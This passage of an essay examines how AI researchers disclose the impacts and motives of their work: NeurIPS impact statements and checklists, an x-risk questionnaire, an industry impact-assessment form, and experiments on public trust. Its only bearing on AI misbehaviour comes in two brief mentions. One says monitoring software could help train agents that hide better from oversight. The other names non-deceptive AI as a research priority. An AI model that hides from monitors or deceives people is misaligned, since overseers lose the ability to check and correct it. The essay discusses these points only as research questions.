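In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the positive and negative effects their work could have on society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, about the same as the model statement above. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

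NeurIPS let authors opt out if their work was very theoretical or had no foreseeable application, and 10% did. The table shows the subject areas where authors opted out most and least often.

| Main subject | Authors opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

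Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though they could have declined. But Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly all the NeurIPS authors who replied had finished their statement within two hours, and almost half within one. Only 16% sought outside help. Some of those who supported the requirement said they most valued the thinking it involved.

Authors also emphasized the positive. Statements contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" on average and 3.6 of "negative", and words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Counting words is a crude method, because an author can describe a benefit, such as a technique that could help hospitals, without using any of the listed words. But Nanayakkara and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read a sample of 300 statements. Some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly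 or said there were none.

This partly supports the objection about exaggeration, although the authors seem to have been more hurried and selective than boastful. NeurIPS set no standard of quality, so authors gained little from writing a careful statement. Grant applicants have much more to gain from an impressive claim. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some authors may have confused the NeurIPS requirement with the impact statements in grant applications, which often focus on benefits.

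The statements also show why Prunkl and Whittlestone want people to define their terms. Some authors considered only immediate effects, such as those within six months, while others considered only new effects created by their work. One author could write "no negative impact" because the harm would take a year to appear, and another because the harm already existed.

Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 24% of the statements they sampled discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour. Ashurst and colleagues think such figures can show which issues machine-learning researchers widely recognise and, by comparison, which they neglect. This modestly supports the claim that openness reveals neglected problems. But a harm may be missing from the statements because it is irrelevant to most of the papers, so someone still has to work out which gaps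 matter.

NeurIPS, however, asked authors about the consequences of their work, not why they had chosen it. An author who worked on privacy because her supervisor told her to and one who feared mass surveillance could have written the same paragraph. Both would also have written it after finishing the paper, when it was too late to choose another topic. Deng and colleagues describe a check that comes earlier in a project, which a group at Stanford University developed in 2020. Researchers there have to consider a project's ethical and social effects before they can get funding, while they can still change it.

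### What the conference asks for now

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist after a year. NeurIPS (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it, and that the organisers wanted to minimise the burden on authors.

The checklist is still compulsory. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they don't need a section on broader impacts but should still consider possible negative effects on society. They can discuss these effects anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counts towards the page limit, unlike the broader impact statement in 2020. A thorough discussion therefore leaves less space for the research.

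Authors answer each question on the checklist with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a sentence or two of justification. According to the NeurIPS (2026) paper template, the answers will appear with the published paper, and "no" is generally not a reason to reject it. Reviewers are also instructed not to penalise authors for being honest about limitations. This gives authors less reason to hide weaknesses, though a reviewer can still penalise them without saying so. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP, a conference on language processing, would also publish authors' completed checklists, which cover potential impacts, with their papers.

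NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal. Suppose one team says it is building a headset to help soldiers kill more efficiently, and another presents the same headset as a navigation aid. The conference would have to reject the frank team's paper but might accept the other's. A rule against certain motives is hard to enforce if authors are the main source of information about their own motives.

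### A questionnaire about existential risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose something like a statement of motives. They say that a wish to reduce existential risk motivates much of AI safety research, but that the literature lacks a grounded discussion of that risk. Their "x-risk sheet" has 15 questions for researchers writing safety papers. Researchers explain how their work should reduce existential risk, describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden and large loss of life, and say whether their results depend on strong theoretical assumptions.

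Authors also have to name one way their work could speed up AI's general capabilities or bring existential risks closer. The instructions for the sheet's opening question suggest that authors answer likely objections or say what would change their minds. If the invented team filled in the sheet, they might have to admit that developers could use their monitoring software to train agents that hide better.

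Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents in complex systems usually have many causes, so research can help prevent disasters indirectly, for instance by making safety features cheaper or improving an organisation's attitude to safety. This is reasonable, but it makes claims about a paper's impact harder to check, because almost any competent paper could improve attitudes to safety a little and nobody could prove that it had not.

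Hendrycks and Mazeika publish their priorities by rating 12 research problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Honest AI, meaning systems that do not deceive people, gets three for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. Transparency gets three, one and one. They call the ratings rough, but publishing them lets critics dispute specific judgements, such as transparency's low score for tractability.

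The sheet does not require authors to give the probability of the harm, state their moral assumptions or explain why they preferred this problem to others. A reader would need that information to understand the choice. The sheet would also be a poor fit for a researcher whose main concern is discrimination in hiring, because she would have to relate her work to existential risk or leave most of the answers blank.

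Hendrycks and Mazeika provide completed sheets for five papers. These examples show that the questions can be answered, but not whether authors would answer candidly or whether readers would think better or worse of a paper that included a sheet. Making the sheets compulsory might also push authors towards dramatic scenarios. Someone who makes image classifiers slightly more reliable would have to imagine how this could save many lives, and could easily start to believe it.

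### Researchers inside companies

Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 computing researchers with experience at 12 technology companies to learn how industry researchers deal with the possible harms of their work. They worked with these researchers and 16 experts to develop a form for assessing the social impact of a research project. Researchers use the form to consider a project's intended uses, the people it could affect, its likely benefits and harms, and ways to reduce the harms.

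Many of the interviewees believed that their research affected society only when a company built it into a product. But they often did not know when or how product teams would use it and had little say in this, so they left responsibility for harm to those teams. Deng and colleagues also describe company cultures that put innovation and speed first, misconceptions about social impact, and a lack of support for anyone who tried to assess it. Researchers in this position lack the information to write a good impact statement, however honest they are.

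Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company, most of them doctoral students, then spent a week applying the seventh version of the form to their current projects. Deng and colleagues asked them how easy and useful they found it, and report both strengths and limitations. They did not analyse what the interns wrote, because this would have revealed unpublished work. The test therefore does not show whether the form helped the interns foresee harms more accurately.

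The team had hoped to test the form on full-time researchers, but some of them feared that describing their current projects would let rivals publish first, and they were reluctant to give up the time. This practical objection to openness is often missing from the philosophical arguments. Competitors can use a statement of why a problem is important, neglected and solvable to choose their own projects. A research group could avoid this by writing its statement at the start, keeping it private and publishing it with the results.

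Two of the form's three designers worked at Microsoft and the third was an intern there. This helped them reach people outsiders rarely get to question, but it also means some interviewees may have been speaking to colleagues. Participants opted out of recording in 11 sessions.

### Experiments on public trust

John's worry about trust can be tested experimentally. In 2017 Kevin Elliott, Aaron McCright and colleagues published two online experiments about an imaginary scientist who studied bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics. They varied whether the scientist disclosed any values and whether the conclusion seemed to fit or conflict with those values. In one experiment the scientist only assessed whether BPA harmed public health, and in the other recommended a policy. The team also accounted for whether participants shared the scientist's values.

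The original study found preliminary evidence that disclosing values can make a scientist less credible. The effect varied with whether participants shared those values, whether the scientist's conclusion went against the disclosed values, and whether the scientist recommended a policy. A 2022 replication by Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato reproduced only some of the findings. Scientists should therefore take the possible loss of trust seriously, but these studies do not establish that openness generally reduces trust.

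The BPA study also differs greatly from the case of the invented team's paper. Its participants were members of the public reading about an imaginary scientist, whereas AI researchers mostly write for reviewers, funders and colleagues, who know more about the subject and many of whom already belong to one of the camps. The scientist also disclosed a general priority, not a probability or a reason for choosing one problem over another. Readers who dislike a researcher's values might still respect the researcher for giving a number that others can check.

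### Tests that nobody seems to have run

An experimenter could test the fear that stating a motive marks an author as a member of a camp by sending real reviewers the same paper on detecting hidden influences in a hiring model, with different openings. A third of the reviewers would read that the authors want to protect women from discrimination, a third that they want to prevent human extinction, and a third would read no motive. If AI ethics reviewers rated the method lower when they read about extinction, and AI safety reviewers rated it lower when they read about discrimination, researchers would have good reason to withhold their motives until after the review.

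Testing Prunkl and Whittlestone's main hope, that openness leads to more productive disagreement, would require a different experiment. Pairs of researchers with opposing priorities could debate which of two projects to fund, with half the pairs first exchanging statements like the model above. Each researcher would then predict what evidence would change the other's mind. If those who had read a statement predicted no better than the rest, openness would have done little to help them understand each other.

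To find out whether stated motives are rationalisations, someone would have to follow research teams for years. Suppose 100 teams each name a result that would make them drop their research problem, and that result later appears for 30 of them. If 25 of the 30 drop the problem, readers can take such statements seriously, but if 25 carry on and offer a new reason, the statements were mostly justifications for work the teams had already decided to do.
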